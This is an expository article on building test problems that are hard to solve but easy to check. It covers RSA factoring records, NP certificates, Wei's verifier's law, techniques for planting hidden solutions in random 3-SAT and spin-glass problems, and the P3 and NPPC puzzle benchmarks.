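# Building test problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

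## Why some answers are easier to check than to find

Some problems have verification asymmetry, which means that checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, but checking a finished one only requires looking along the rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists have studied this property since the 1970s, and cryptographers rely on it to protect messages. People who test AI systems now use it to write exam questions.

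Someone who sets a school exam knows the subject better than the pupils, so marking is tedious but seldom difficult. Marking becomes harder when the candidate may be more capable than the examiner. Aaronson (2026) mentions a recent case in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his computer science blog. Three researchers published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. By their own account, an AI model produced the main ideas, and their first job was to verify them carefully. Three experts can do that for one result, but nobody can do it for a test of several hundred questions, so the examiner looks for questions that are easy to mark even when the examiner can't solve them.

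The solving effort of a question is the time, money or computation needed to find an acceptable answer. The checking effort is what is needed to decide whether a given answer is acceptable. The verifier is the program, person or model that makes this decision. A false accept is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, and a false reject is a right answer that it turns down. False accepts overstate the candidate's ability and false rejects understate it, so a check that takes little effort is worth little if it often makes these errors.

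### Factoring, small and large

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051 takes a search. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which fails 22 times before reaching 83. Checking a proposed answer of 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication.

The imbalance grows quickly with the size of the number, as a long public record shows. In 1991 the company behind the RSA encryption system published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, to encourage research into factoring. The largest factored so far is RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, dates the factorisation to 19 September 2026, credits Anthropic's model Claude as a partner, and prints both factors, each 135 digits long. According to the record table at *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these attempts, the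 computation took about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), spread over ten days and up to 2,048 processors. That is close to a billion processor-seconds, whereas any laptop can multiply the two factors back together in a tiny fraction of a second.

(The names are a trap. As Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, points out, the figure in an RSA number's name counts decimal digits in some cases and binary digits in others. RSA-250 and RSA-260 are therefore smaller than RSA-896, but larger than RSA-768.)

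Dividing by every prime in turn would be hopeless here, since there are around 2 × 10¹³² primes to try before the smaller factor turns up. The method that works at this size, the number field sieve, grows out of a trick that also cracks 8051. Notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits: (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). For a large number no such pair of squares is lying about, so the sieve assembles one. A sieving stage collects a huge stock of partial relations between numbers that break up into small primes. A matrix stage then looks for a combination of them in which every prime occurs an even number of times, which makes both sides perfect squares. For RSA-250, the record from 2020, Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, gives 2,450 core-years of sieving and 250 for the matrix, on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. (A core-year is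 a year's work by one core of an ordinary processor, so these figures do not compare directly with GPU-years.)

The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as numbers get larger. RSA-260 has ten more decimal digits than RSA-250, and Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, expected it to take roughly three times as much computation to factor, according to his interview for Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Checking a factor still takes a single division. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number, the size in common use today, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Multiplying the factors by the schoolbook method to check them would take only about five times as many steps. The larger figure is extrapolated from a formula that leaves out memory and other practical limits,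 so only its order of magnitude is worth trusting.

How hard a problem is to solve also depends on when it is attempted. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, used a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999. The 2026 records came from moving existing factoring software onto graphics processors, with help from AI tools. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents have since found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. These advances did not change the work needed to check a factor. A test builder who relies on factoring can count on checking to stay easy, but has to keep revising the estimate of how hard the problems are to solve.

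### Certificates, NP and the worst case

In the example above, 83 is a certificate, which is an object that shows an answer is right and that anyone can check quickly. For another example, suppose a delivery firm asks whether any round trip through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips, but if one is short enough, that trip is a certificate, because a clerk can add up its 50 distances and compare the total with the limit.

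Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which theorists usually treat as "quickly". NP includes the class P, which contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time.

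The definition requires a certificate for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. If no trip under 1,000 kilometres exists, there may be no short way to prove it. So it is better for a test to ask for the trip than to ask whether one exists. Asking for the object also makes guessing ineffective, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a 135-digit factor.

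Whether P and NP are the same class is the best-known open question in the field. If they were the same, every problem with quickly checkable answers could also be solved quickly, in the theorist's sense of quick. Aaronson puts his confidence that they differ at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a respected conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. He raised it to 96% in November 2026, when both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns which formulas can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications. The general belief that finding answers is harder than checking them is still unproven, and rests on decades of failure to find fast methods.

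Puzzle designers often advertise that their puzzle is "NP-complete". A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly.

Worst-case hardness means that difficult instances exist somewhere in an infinite family, but it doesn't establish that any particular puzzle is difficult. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this. In its format, a puzzle is a short program, and the solver has to find an input that makes the program return "true". The paper shows that deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. Yet in one of its puzzles, which a beginner can do in a minute, the solver only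 has to find a piece of text that yields "Hello world" when the solver reverses it and adds "world" to the end. In another puzzle from the same NP-complete family, the solver has to find a factor of a 60-digit number.

In complexity theory, hardness applies only when one method has to solve many instances of a problem. A single puzzle can't be hard in this sense, because a very short program with the answer written into it can print that answer immediately.

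A test builder wants average-case hardness, which means that the problem is hard on typical inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Any claim of hardness depends on that distribution. Factoring is thought to be hard for the product of two large random primes of similar size, even though nobody has shown it to be NP-complete and most specialists doubt that it is. A random number of the same length is often easy to start factoring, since half of all numbers are even. Blake (2026) describes a fast method for products in which one prime is close to a multiple of a power of some fraction, such as a high power of 3/2. Given the right fraction, the method takes time that grows only with the cube of the number's length. Blake's analysis finds no threat to ordinary RSA numbers, whose primes have no such pattern, but a builder who chose tidy-looking primes for convenience could publish a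 problem that looks as hard as RSA-896 and can be solved in moments.

### Wei's examples and verifier's law

Outside mathematics, the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it are harder to measure, but they can still be compared. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei that introduced many people in machine learning to the idea, makes this comparison for everyday tasks. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Wei says the same of the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can check by trying the site. Wei also lists BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may take hundreds of web pages to find but only a direct search to confirm.

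For some tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again, and following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one. For other tasks, checking takes more work. An essay full of factual claims may take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

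The Instagram example is weak because a layperson can check only part of whether the site works. They can see that pages load and photographs appear, but will not notice that the site stores passwords insecurely or will fail under a million visitors. If they approve a site with such faults, that is a false accept. A full check would need engineers, which would narrow the gap in difficulty between building the site and checking it. Factoring does not have this problem, because multiplying the factors tests everything the question asked for.

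Wei's observation that people can create asymmetry by preparation is more useful to test builders. A competition math problem may be slow to mark from scratch, but marking takes a moment with an answer key (a stored correct answer to compare replies with). Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a good collection of test cases does most of the checking in seconds, which is how the programming-practice site LeetCode works. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would speed up the marking, but an obscure name would still need looking up.

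Preparing an answer key moves the work of solving to an earlier stage, since someone had to solve the competition problem before the key existed. An answer key therefore ordinarily covers only problems that the people or machines that compiled it could solve, whereas multiplication can confirm factors that no human could have found.

Wei goes on to state a "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A companion prediction holds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a model makes many attempts and a program rewards the good ones. Whoever has a verifier has the reward, and can start training. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

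1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Packing problems meet all five conditions. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by proposing, scoring and refining candidates. Each slightly smaller outer hexagon counts as progress. Factoring meets the first four conditions but not continuous reward, because a guess with one wrong digit earns no credit and doesn't show which digit to change. Wei says most AI benchmarks share this defect and suggests getting around it by averaging right-or-wrong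 marks over many questions.

The condition about noise deserves more attention than it usually gets, because training and testing both involve many attempts. A verifier that is excellent for marking a single answer can be a poor one when a model makes many attempts at the same question. Suppose a verifier passes only one wrong answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent. If a model submits a thousand wrong answers to one question, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

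Wei's statement is loose for a law. "Proportional" has no units here, and any unsolved problem can be excused as not "possible to solve". For example, a factorization of the 2048-bit RSA number would be trivial to verify and nobody has found one, but perhaps no feasible method exists. The statement works better as a forecast, since Wei expects solvable problems that meet all five conditions to be solved within a few years. Whether or not the forecast is right, a question that is easy to mark is also easy to train on, so the feature that makes these tests possible probably also shortens their useful life.

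### What the test builder knows

Builders of such tests differ in how much they know about the answer, and the things that can go wrong differ with it.

Some builders know the answer because they made the problem from it. The RSA company chose two primes, multiplied them, and published the product. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Building a problem this way guarantees that a solution exists, and the builder doesn't have to find it. However, the answer can leak. The primes may escape from a file, or the way the problem was made may leave a pattern in it, as with the special primes that Blake's method exploits. Publishing the answer has the same effect. Cook and Weis have put the factors of RSA-260 and RSA-896 on open web pages, so a model that can search the web, or that saw those pages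 in training, can copy them. The verifier will correctly accept the copied factors, but the score will no longer measure the ability to factor.

Other builders store an answer they found by separate means, such as having experts solve the question or running a slow but reliable program. If this answer key is wrong, the test rejects everyone who solved the problem and accepts anyone who makes the same mistake. Even a correct key will reject good answers if the question has several and the key lists only one. For example, one puzzle from Schuster and colleagues requires a piece of code that evaluates to itself. Their own solution was 88 characters long, and the language model GPT-3 found one of five characters. A comparison with the stored solution would have rejected it, but their puzzle program ran the code and accepted it.

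Their dataset has reference solutions for 386 of its 397 problems, but the marking never uses them. The team did use stored results to set problems that ask for the best of something, such as the shortest path between two points. Measuring a path isn't enough to confirm that it is the shortest, so the team first solved the problem, hid the program that solved it, and asked for a path that meets a bound based on the result. Unlike an answer key, this bound allows a solver to pass with a better solution than the team's. If the team's solution was slightly worse than the optimum, the puzzle is only slightly easier than intended.

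Some builders know no answer to their own problem and have only a program that checks answers. Schuster and colleagues included a handful of such puzzles, drawn from major open problems. One concerns the Collatz process, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Every starting number that anyone has tried eventually reaches 1 and then cycles through 4, 2 and 1. The puzzle asks for a different cycle. Checking a proposed cycle takes only simple arithmetic, but most mathematicians believe that no other cycle exists. If they are right, the puzzle has no solution, and the team acknowledge that a perfect score on their dataset would then be impossible. When a model fails this puzzle, we can't tell from its score whether the model is weak or the task is impossible. An unfactored RSA number is known to have a solution, because quick tests can show that a number is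 composite without revealing its factors.

A builder without an answer also has nothing to test the checking program with, so a loophole can go unnoticed until a solver finds it. The program for the factoring puzzle requires the proposed divisor to lie strictly between 1 and the number itself. Without this rule, the answer "1" would pass, since 1 divides every number. Schuster and colleagues searched automatically for such trivial solutions by trying small integers and common strings on each puzzle. They also added a time limit and checks on the type of the answer. These precautions catch the obvious loopholes, but they cannot show that a checking program tests exactly what its author intended.

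### A property of problems and a property of models

Verification asymmetry is a property of the problem and would exist even if no AI did. The generation–verification gap, which often goes by similar names, is how much better a model judges answers than it produces them. One can exist without the other. A model that is bad at long multiplication may be unable to tell a correct factorisation of RSA-896 from a false one, in which case it has no gap on a problem with an enormous asymmetry. Conversely, a model might judge essays fairly well while writing poor ones, although thoroughly fact-checking an essay takes more work than writing it.

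The difference matters most when a model may try many times. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on their 397 problems. It solved up to 18% with one attempt per problem and 80% with 1,000. Codex did not need to recognise its own correct answers, because the puzzle program checked each attempt. The team could also improve a solver on the remaining puzzles by feeding its confirmed solutions back into it, without anyone supplying an answer. Without the puzzle program, the model or a person would have to find any correct answer among the 1,000 attempts. How often a model can do that depends on its generation–verification gap, which has to be measured for each model and cannot be inferred from the problem.

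## Hiding a solution inside a random logic problem

The RSA company chose its primes first and built the problem around them, and the same approach works for logic problems. Researchers call this planting, and they call the chosen answer a planted solution. Planting a solution in a random logic formula takes only a few lines of code, but the most obvious code makes the solution easy to find.

The usual choice is 3-SAT, in which each variable can be true or false. A literal is either a variable or its negation, which is true when the variable is false. A clause joins three literals on different variables with "or", and holds if at least one of them is true. A formula is a list of clauses. Solving it means finding an assignment (a choice of true or false for every variable) that makes every clause hold. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and checking an assignment takes one pass down the list.

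To plant a solution, a builder first picks an assignment at random. Suppose it makes a true, b false, c true and d false. The builder then draws random clauses, choosing three variables each time and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to negate it. If the assignment satisfies the clause, the builder keeps it. The clause "not a, or b, or d" has to go, because all three of its literals are false. After some more draws the formula might look like this:

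1. a, or b, or not c
2. not a, or not b, or d
3. b, or c, or d
4. a, or not b, or d
5. not a, or c, or not d
6. a, or not c, or not d
7. not b, or c, or not d

The planted assignment satisfies all seven clauses, so the formula has a solution. Four of the 16 possible assignments satisfy it, so a checker that accepts only the planted one would reject the other three correct answers.

### Where the hard formulas are

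Planting is needed because random formulas are not reliably both hard and solvable. Whether they have a solution depends mostly on the number of clauses per variable. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and r clauses per variable the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn). When r is above 5.19, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. Most formulas stop having solutions at a lower r, but a few with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, give the threshold as 4.27 clauses per variable, below which large random formulas almost always have a solution and above which they almost never do.

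That figure comes from methods in statistical physics that are partly heuristic. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) credits Ding and others with proving that a sharp threshold exists when clauses have enough literals.

The hardest random formulas lie near the threshold, because formulas with few clauses have many solutions and those with very many lead to contradictions early in the search. But a builder can't tell which formulas near the threshold have solutions without solving them. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, point out that filtering out the unsolvable ones takes a complete solver (one that either finds a solution or proves that none exists), which limits the size and difficulty of the formulas that remain. Without the filter, a failed search could mean that the solver missed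 a solution or that none exists, as with the Collatz puzzle. Planting guarantees a solution at any size and density.

### How the hidden assignment leaks

The three variables in a clause can be negated in eight patterns. Seven of these are allowed, because the hidden assignment must satisfy the clause and only one pattern makes all three literals false. Any one literal is true under the hidden assignment in four of the seven allowed patterns and false in three. A literal in the finished formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%.

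The seven clauses above have exactly this share, with 12 true literals out of 21. A solver can exploit it by counting how often each variable appears plain and how often negated. The variable a appears three times plain and twice negated, which suggests setting it to true. The variable b appears twice plain and three times negated, which suggests false, and c appears three times plain and twice negated, which suggests true. The variable d appears three times each way, and with the other three set as the counts suggest, either value of d completes a solution.

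With more variables, this vote's reliability depends on how often each variable appears. At 4.27 clauses per variable, each appears about 13 times on average, and the majority is right for roughly 70% of them. At 100 clauses per variable, it is right for more than 99%. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a majority vote solves naively planted formulas in time proportional to their length. Even near the threshold, 70% is much better than a random guess, and the same bias can guide a solver that improves an assignment step by step, even if it never counts appearances explicitly.

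### Two ways to cancel the bias

Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) removed the bias in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* by making clauses with more true literals less likely. Their generator draws a clause with t true literals with probability proportional to qᵗ, where q is below 1, whereas naive planting uses q = 1.

The right value of q follows from the vote. For any three variables, three patterns have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. A clause with one true literal and two false ones adds one net vote against the hidden assignment. A clause with two true literals adds one net vote for it, and a clause with three adds three. The votes cancel when

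3q = 3q² + 3q³.

Dividing by 3q gives q² + q = 1, so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At this value, clauses with one true literal rise from 43% of the formula to 57%, and clauses with three true literals fall from 14% to 7%.

If q is smaller still, the majority points away from the hidden assignment. Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive, but they mislead only a solver that follows the majority. At q = 0.3, a literal agrees with the hidden assignment about 42% of the time, so someone who knows how the formula was generated can set every variable against the majority and do slightly better than following the majority does on a naive formula.

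Achlioptas and colleagues had tried another method a year earlier. They hid an assignment together with its opposite, in which every variable has the other value. To keep both as solutions, the builder discards any clause whose three literals are all true under the first assignment, as well as any whose literals are all false. Each literal is true in three of the six remaining patterns, so counting how often a variable appears with and without negation doesn't reveal its hidden value.

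Both teams tested their formulas on several solvers. zChaff is a complete solver that tries values, follows their consequences and backtracks. On formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and at least 20 clauses per variable, Achlioptas and colleagues found that zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer branchings when the formula hid a single assignment naively. Hiding an opposite pair removed almost all of this advantage. For Satz, another complete solver, naive formulas were about as hard as the rest. Satz always tries "false" first, so it makes no use of the majority.

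WalkSAT is an incomplete solver that starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, sometimes greedily and sometimes at random. Below the threshold, with 10,000 variables, it took as long to solve formulas with a hidden pair as ordinary random ones. But the hidden-pair formulas became much easier when Achlioptas and colleagues started it from an assignment that matched one of the pair on 75% of the variables. The pulls toward the two hidden assignments cancel only at the midpoint between them, so a solver that drifts far enough toward one starts to be pulled toward it.

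Jia and colleagues compared the methods above the threshold, where ordinary random formulas have no solutions. They also used Survey Propagation, an incomplete solver from statistical physics that passes messages between clauses and variables.

| What the formula hides | Chance that a literal agrees | Clauses per variable up to which Survey Propagation succeeds | Growth of WalkSAT's running time at 5.5 clauses per variable |
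|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 4.25 | – |
| One assignment, naively | 4/7 | 5.6 | polynomial |
| An assignment and its opposite | 1/2 | 4.8 | polynomial |
| One assignment, q = 0.618 | 1/2 | 4.25 | exponential |

By these measures, the weighting is the better fix. The deceptive formulas were even harder for WalkSAT. With q = 0.4 and only 200 variables, it typically couldn't solve formulas with more than about five clauses per variable within 100 million flips.

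### Quiet planting

Experiments like these show only that particular solvers missed the hidden assignment. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) looked for conditions under which planted problems have the same statistical properties as random ones, so that nothing about a problem reveals that it was planted. They called this quiet planting.

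One example is graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The builder gives every point a random colour and then adds random links between points of different colours. For large networks with few enough links, the result is equivalent to a random network, but the builder already knows a solution. With five colours and 100,000 points, a local-search solver made the same progress on networks built this way as on random ones.

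As links are added, random networks eventually stop having any valid colouring, but a planted network still has the one its builder put there. Over a range of densities beyond that point, no method that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find the hidden colouring in reasonable time. With k colours, it becomes easy to find once points have more than (k − 1)² links on average, which is 16 for five colours. With three colours, planted problems are easy at every density.

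Krzakala and Zdeborová said that their results did not cover satisfiability. Before planting, no point in a colouring problem favours any colour. But in a random 3-SAT formula, a variable that happens to appear more often without negation than with it is already biased towards "true", and planting disturbs these biases.

In their 2012 paper, Krzakala and colleagues applied the idea to satisfiability by weighting clauses. They found that the value 0.618 makes planting quiet only up to 2.99 clauses per variable, where formulas are easy to solve anyway. Above that, two standard methods, simulated annealing and belief propagation, move towards the hidden assignment. Simulated annealing makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer harmful ones as it goes, while belief propagation passes estimates of each variable's value around the formula.

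Pairs of literals still reveal information about the hidden assignment. At q = 0.618, a single literal is true exactly half the time, but two literals in the same clause have opposite truth values 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% in an unplanted clause. The excess of opposite pairs over equal ones, x, is 0.618 − 0.382 = 0.236. For balanced weightings, according to the formula in Krzakala and colleagues' paper, the hidden assignment starts to attract these methods at a density of 1/(6x²), which here is 1/(6 × 0.236²) = 2.99.

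The builder can remove the excess by keeping only clauses with one or three true literals, with three of the first kind for each of the second. Then neither single literals nor pairs show any bias. But every clause now has an odd number of true literals, so it can be written as a linear equation in zeros and ones, and a computer can solve thousands of these together by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Including a few clauses with two true literals makes some of those equations false, but the hidden assignment still satisfies every clause. If these clauses make up a tenth of the formula, and the other proportions keep single literals balanced, the same calculation raises the limit from 2.99 to 37.5 clauses per variable. In 2012 Krzakala and colleagues counted formulas of this kind among the hardest solvable 3-SAT problems known. They based this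 on a physicist's calculation about particular families of algorithms and make no claim about others.

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) gives a more general account. Let r now be the size of the smallest group of literals in a clause whose truth values show a bias. It is 1 for naive planting, 2 for the 0.618 weighting and 3 for the version with odd numbers of true literals. Known efficient methods, apart from algebraic ones such as Gaussian elimination, need about n^(r/2) clauses to recover the assignment, but about n log n clauses are enough to make it the only solution. With 10,000 variables and r = 3, and ignoring constant factors, recovering the assignment takes a million clauses, while making it unique takes about 92,000. Between those two numbers, the formula has only one solution, but no known non-algebraic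 method finds it efficiently.

Feldman and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable for statistical algorithms, which use the clauses only to estimate averages. This class includes simulated annealing and most standard optimisation methods but not Gaussian elimination, so the builder still has to add some kind of noise.

Ahmadi and colleagues recently extended the method to hide several solutions at once. They use error-correcting codes to choose the negations, and can place the solutions at any distances from one another. With clauses of seven literals, a standard code allows 15 hidden solutions, but r drops from 7 to 3. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, has used these formulas to test solvers, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that the formulas were among the most challenging the project generated.

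### Testing a quantum annealer

Planting is even more useful when a problem asks for the best answer, since scoring an answer doesn't show that no other answer scores better. Physicists ran into this difficulty when testing whether the quantum annealers sold by D-Wave were faster than ordinary computers. These machines look for the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. Each spin points up or down, and each coupling between two spins favours either the same direction or opposite ones. Violating a coupling raises the energy. Earlier tests relied on exact solvers to find the minimum, but these soon become too slow as the number of spins grows.

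Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, planted the minimum instead. They chose a random arrangement of spins and drew random loops along the connections of the D-Wave chip. On each loop they set every coupling to suit the arrangement, then reversed one at random. Going once round a loop, the spins must change direction an even number of times. After the reversal, satisfying every coupling would take an odd number of changes, so every arrangement violates at least one coupling. The planted arrangement violates exactly one on each loop, the fewest possible, so it is also the best arrangement when the loops are added together. The list of loops certifies the minimum, but recovering that list from the combined couplings is practically impossible.

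The number of loops per spin controls the difficulty. When there are few loops, they hardly overlap, so each is a small, easy problem. When there are many, the reversed couplings tend to cancel out. The hardest problems had about 0.17 loops per spin.

Hen and colleagues ran a D-Wave Two with up to 503 quantum bits against several classical algorithms. Each run could miss the minimum, so they calculated how many runs would give a 99% chance of finding it at least once. If each run succeeds 10% of the time, that takes 44 runs. They compared how quickly the total time grew with problem size. On the hardest problems, the machine's time grew faster than that of the best classical methods, which ruled out a quantum speedup there. On easier problems, with 0.4 or more loops per spin, the machine's time appeared to grow more slowly than theirs.

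That apparent advantage is weak evidence. The machine took at least 20 microseconds per run, longer than small problems needed. This inflated its times on those problems, so its run times seemed to grow more slowly with problem size than they did. The hardware also set the couplings imprecisely, so it was sometimes, in the team's words, "giving the right solution to the wrong problem". Planting established the right answers but could not correct for either fault.

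Later work gave builders more control over difficulty. In *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019) studied a different planting method on square grids of spins and found that changing its settings made the problems much easier or harder.

### Professor Grouse and Pessiland

Researchers hoped each of these recipes would produce hard problems with known solutions. Whether any recipe can do so is an open question in complexity theory. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) explains the question with a story. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have embarrassed a schoolteacher by instantly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can later present to the class. Whether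 such a problem exists depends on which of five possible worlds they live in.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close to it holds, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could demonstrate. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day.

Grouse wins in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist. Grouse picks a secret x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks the class for any input that gives y. In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography is also possible, so Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and agree on a problem that they can both answer but Gauss can't. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the world closest to ours because nobody knew how to break RSA, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

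One-way functions are also necessary for making hard problems with known answers, because a planted problem is hard on typical draws only if the program that makes it is a one-way function. The program turns a series of coin tosses into a formula, which is easy to do. If reversing it were also easy, a solver could take the published formula, work out a series of tosses that produces it, and read off a satisfying assignment. The tosses might differ from the builder's, but any series that produces the formula also contains an assignment that satisfies it.

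The connection has practical uses in cryptography. Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function that applies a fixed rule to many small, randomly chosen groups of bits from a secret string. Recovering the string is closely related to recovering a planted assignment, so the lower bounds of Feldman and colleagues are evidence that the function is secure. As with 3-SAT, that evidence does not cover algebraic attacks.

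Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Whether they must exist if P and NP differ is a long-standing open question, according to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*.

The remaining world is Pessiland, which Impagliazzo considers the worst of the five. Hard problems are easy to generate there, but there are no one-way functions, so every method of planting a solution in a problem makes the solution easy to find. Grouse can set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. A test builder in Pessiland could still publish random formulas near 4.27 clauses per variable and check any assignment submitted, but would learn little from a failed search.

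## Puzzles that can be made harder without limit

Many test builders choose a family of puzzles with a size setting, such as the number of variables or towns, and increase it when models start to do well. This gives them an unlimited supply of new puzzles. But larger puzzles aren't always harder, and a model can fail a large one for reasons that have little to do with the puzzle.

### Puzzles written as programs

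Schuster and colleagues called their dataset of programming puzzles P3. Each puzzle is a short program f that checks the solver's input, and three of them show the range:

| Puzzle | What f checks | What the solver has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| String | The text, reversed and followed by "world", equals "Hello world" | "Hello" and a space, written backwards |
| Tower of Hanoi | Every move is legal and all eight disks end on the third peg | At least 255 moves |
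| Factoring | The number d lies strictly between 1 and a given 60-digit number, and divides it | A factor, which takes an advanced algorithm to find |

In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the seven on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. P3 lets the solver submit either the list of moves or a program that produces it, and the program needs only a few lines.

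Codex, the OpenAI model that the team tested, did worse than human programmers. The team gave 30 puzzles to 21 employees of a software company, with six minutes for each puzzle. Those with less than three years of Python experience solved 22.9 on average, and the rest solved 26.2. Codex needed about 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the less experienced group. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to take Codex more tries, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The study was small, but it suggests that the puzzles test a kind of difficulty that programmers would recognise.

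Many P3 problems are templates that can produce any number of puzzles, and a solver that succeeds on one may fail on the next. The team took 35 problems for which two of its simpler solvers had both solved the standard puzzle, and generated 700 new puzzles from them. The solvers solved 75% and 79% of the new puzzles, compared with 100% of the standard ones.

With 1,000 tries, no version of Codex solved more than 8 of P3's 23 classic puzzles, but in 2026 an agent with a logic solver got full marks on a collection, described below, that covers many similar classics. Standard software factors a 60-digit number in seconds, so a model that can run it can solve that puzzle too. The P3 problems most likely to stay hard are the few built on open questions. In one of them, learning parity with noise, the task is to solve simultaneous equations in zeros and ones when some of the equations are false.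 The best planted formulas in the previous section include the same kind of noise so that Gaussian elimination fails on them.

### Twenty-five NP-complete problems

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NPPC, a benchmark that relies entirely on the size setting to adjust difficulty. It covers 25 NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT, bin packing and the travelling salesman problem, and has a generator and a verifier for each. The generator takes settings such as the number of variables and clauses, and can produce any number of instances. It constructs each instance to have at least one solution, and the verifier accepts that solution or any other that works. When the verifier rejects an answer, it gives the reason, for example that a salesman's route is longer than the target.

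Each problem has about ten difficulty levels. In 3-SAT, level 1 has 5 variables and 5 clauses, and level 10 has 80 of each. The team ran ten models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 of the problems, with 90 instances per level. At level 10, nearly all of the models scored around 10% or less. On 3-SAT, DeepSeek-R1's score fell most slowly but still ended at 15% or below. The clear exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the superstring problem, which asks for a short text that contains every string on a list. It solved more than half of the level-10 instances, although each question was over 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

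Yang and colleagues chose the settings by hand, then used the scores of real models to adjust the scale so that success is above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. They deny that this is circular, because the scores only helped to order and bound settings that people had already chosen. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, but it means that strong models' scores of below 10% at level 10 mostly reflect where the scale was set to end.

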